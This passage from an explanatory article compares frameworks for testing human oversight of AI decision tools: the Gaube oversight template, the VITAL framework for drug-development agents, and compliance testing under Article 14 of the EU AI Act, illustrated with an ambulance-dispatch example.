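A company can test all of this and still not know who is supposed to act on the results. The oversight template by Gaube and colleagues addresses this. The person filling it in describes the task and its oversight, and has to consider three kinds of oversight separately. Real-time oversight covers single outputs, as when a dispatcher rejects one ranking. Systemic oversight means looking for patterns over weeks or months, as the Swedish committee did. Compliance oversight means enforcing laws and contracts. For each kind, the template covers who monitors which signals and how often, how these people assess the risk, what rules they use to decide, and how they can intervene.

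The framework also contains five questions for finding weak points. Do the overseers have the right information? Can they notice it? Do they interpret it correctly? Can they act? Is there an intervention that would work in the circumstances? A dispatch centre might answer yes to the first four but no to the fifth, because nobody can call an ambulance back once it has picked up a patient.

The researchers applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight in a way that could leave each relying on the other. The researchers found that filling it in well takes people who know the work, the technology and the rules. The framework's own developers ran these trials, which suggest that the template prompts useful questions but don't show that oversight works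 better in organisations that use it.

### Validating human review like any other safeguard

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, has companies first assess the risk as if there were no safeguards, including what the agent could do if its restrictions failed. They then list human review as one of the safeguards and test it as part of the workflow. By contrast, companies often classify an AI system as low risk because a person checks its output.

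For the dispatch tool, the company would start by assuming that every wrong ranking sends the ambulance to the wrong patient. It could assume a lower risk only to the extent that it had evidence of dispatchers catching the errors. Engineers treat fire doors and backup generators the same way, and this approach would have immediately exposed the weakness of Cigna's reviews. The framework draws on 113 documents and interviews with 18 experts. Its developers, most of whom work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA and IQVIA, applied it to four kinds of work but have not yet shown that different assessors would reach the same conclusions with it.

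### Testing compliance with the law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no detection rate or other pass mark for human oversight. In 2025 Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum described the dilemma this creates for inspectors. Using a checklist is cheap, but an inspector may pass an arrangement that doesn't work. Testing real overseers with the real system is expensive and shows only how well oversight works in that setting.

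A checklist can confirm that the dispatch tool has an override button, that staff have had training and that someone has written down who is responsible. The Polish job centres would have met some of these requirements, since clerks had the right to change a profile. A test would give dispatchers wrong rankings and count how many they rejected. Someone would then have to decide whether rejecting 60% of them is good enough. That should depend on how often the tool is wrong and how well dispatchers do without it.

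A reasonable compromise is to use the checklist everywhere and reserve tests for systems whose errors could do serious harm. It is unclear, though, how long a test result stays valid. The Swedish team retrained its model twice in less than four years, and after each change dispatchers may have faced different errors from the ones they had learned to expect. Repeating the full 30-participant validation each time could discourage a company from making improvements that patients need. A shorter test on the cases that the old and new models rank differently would take much less work.
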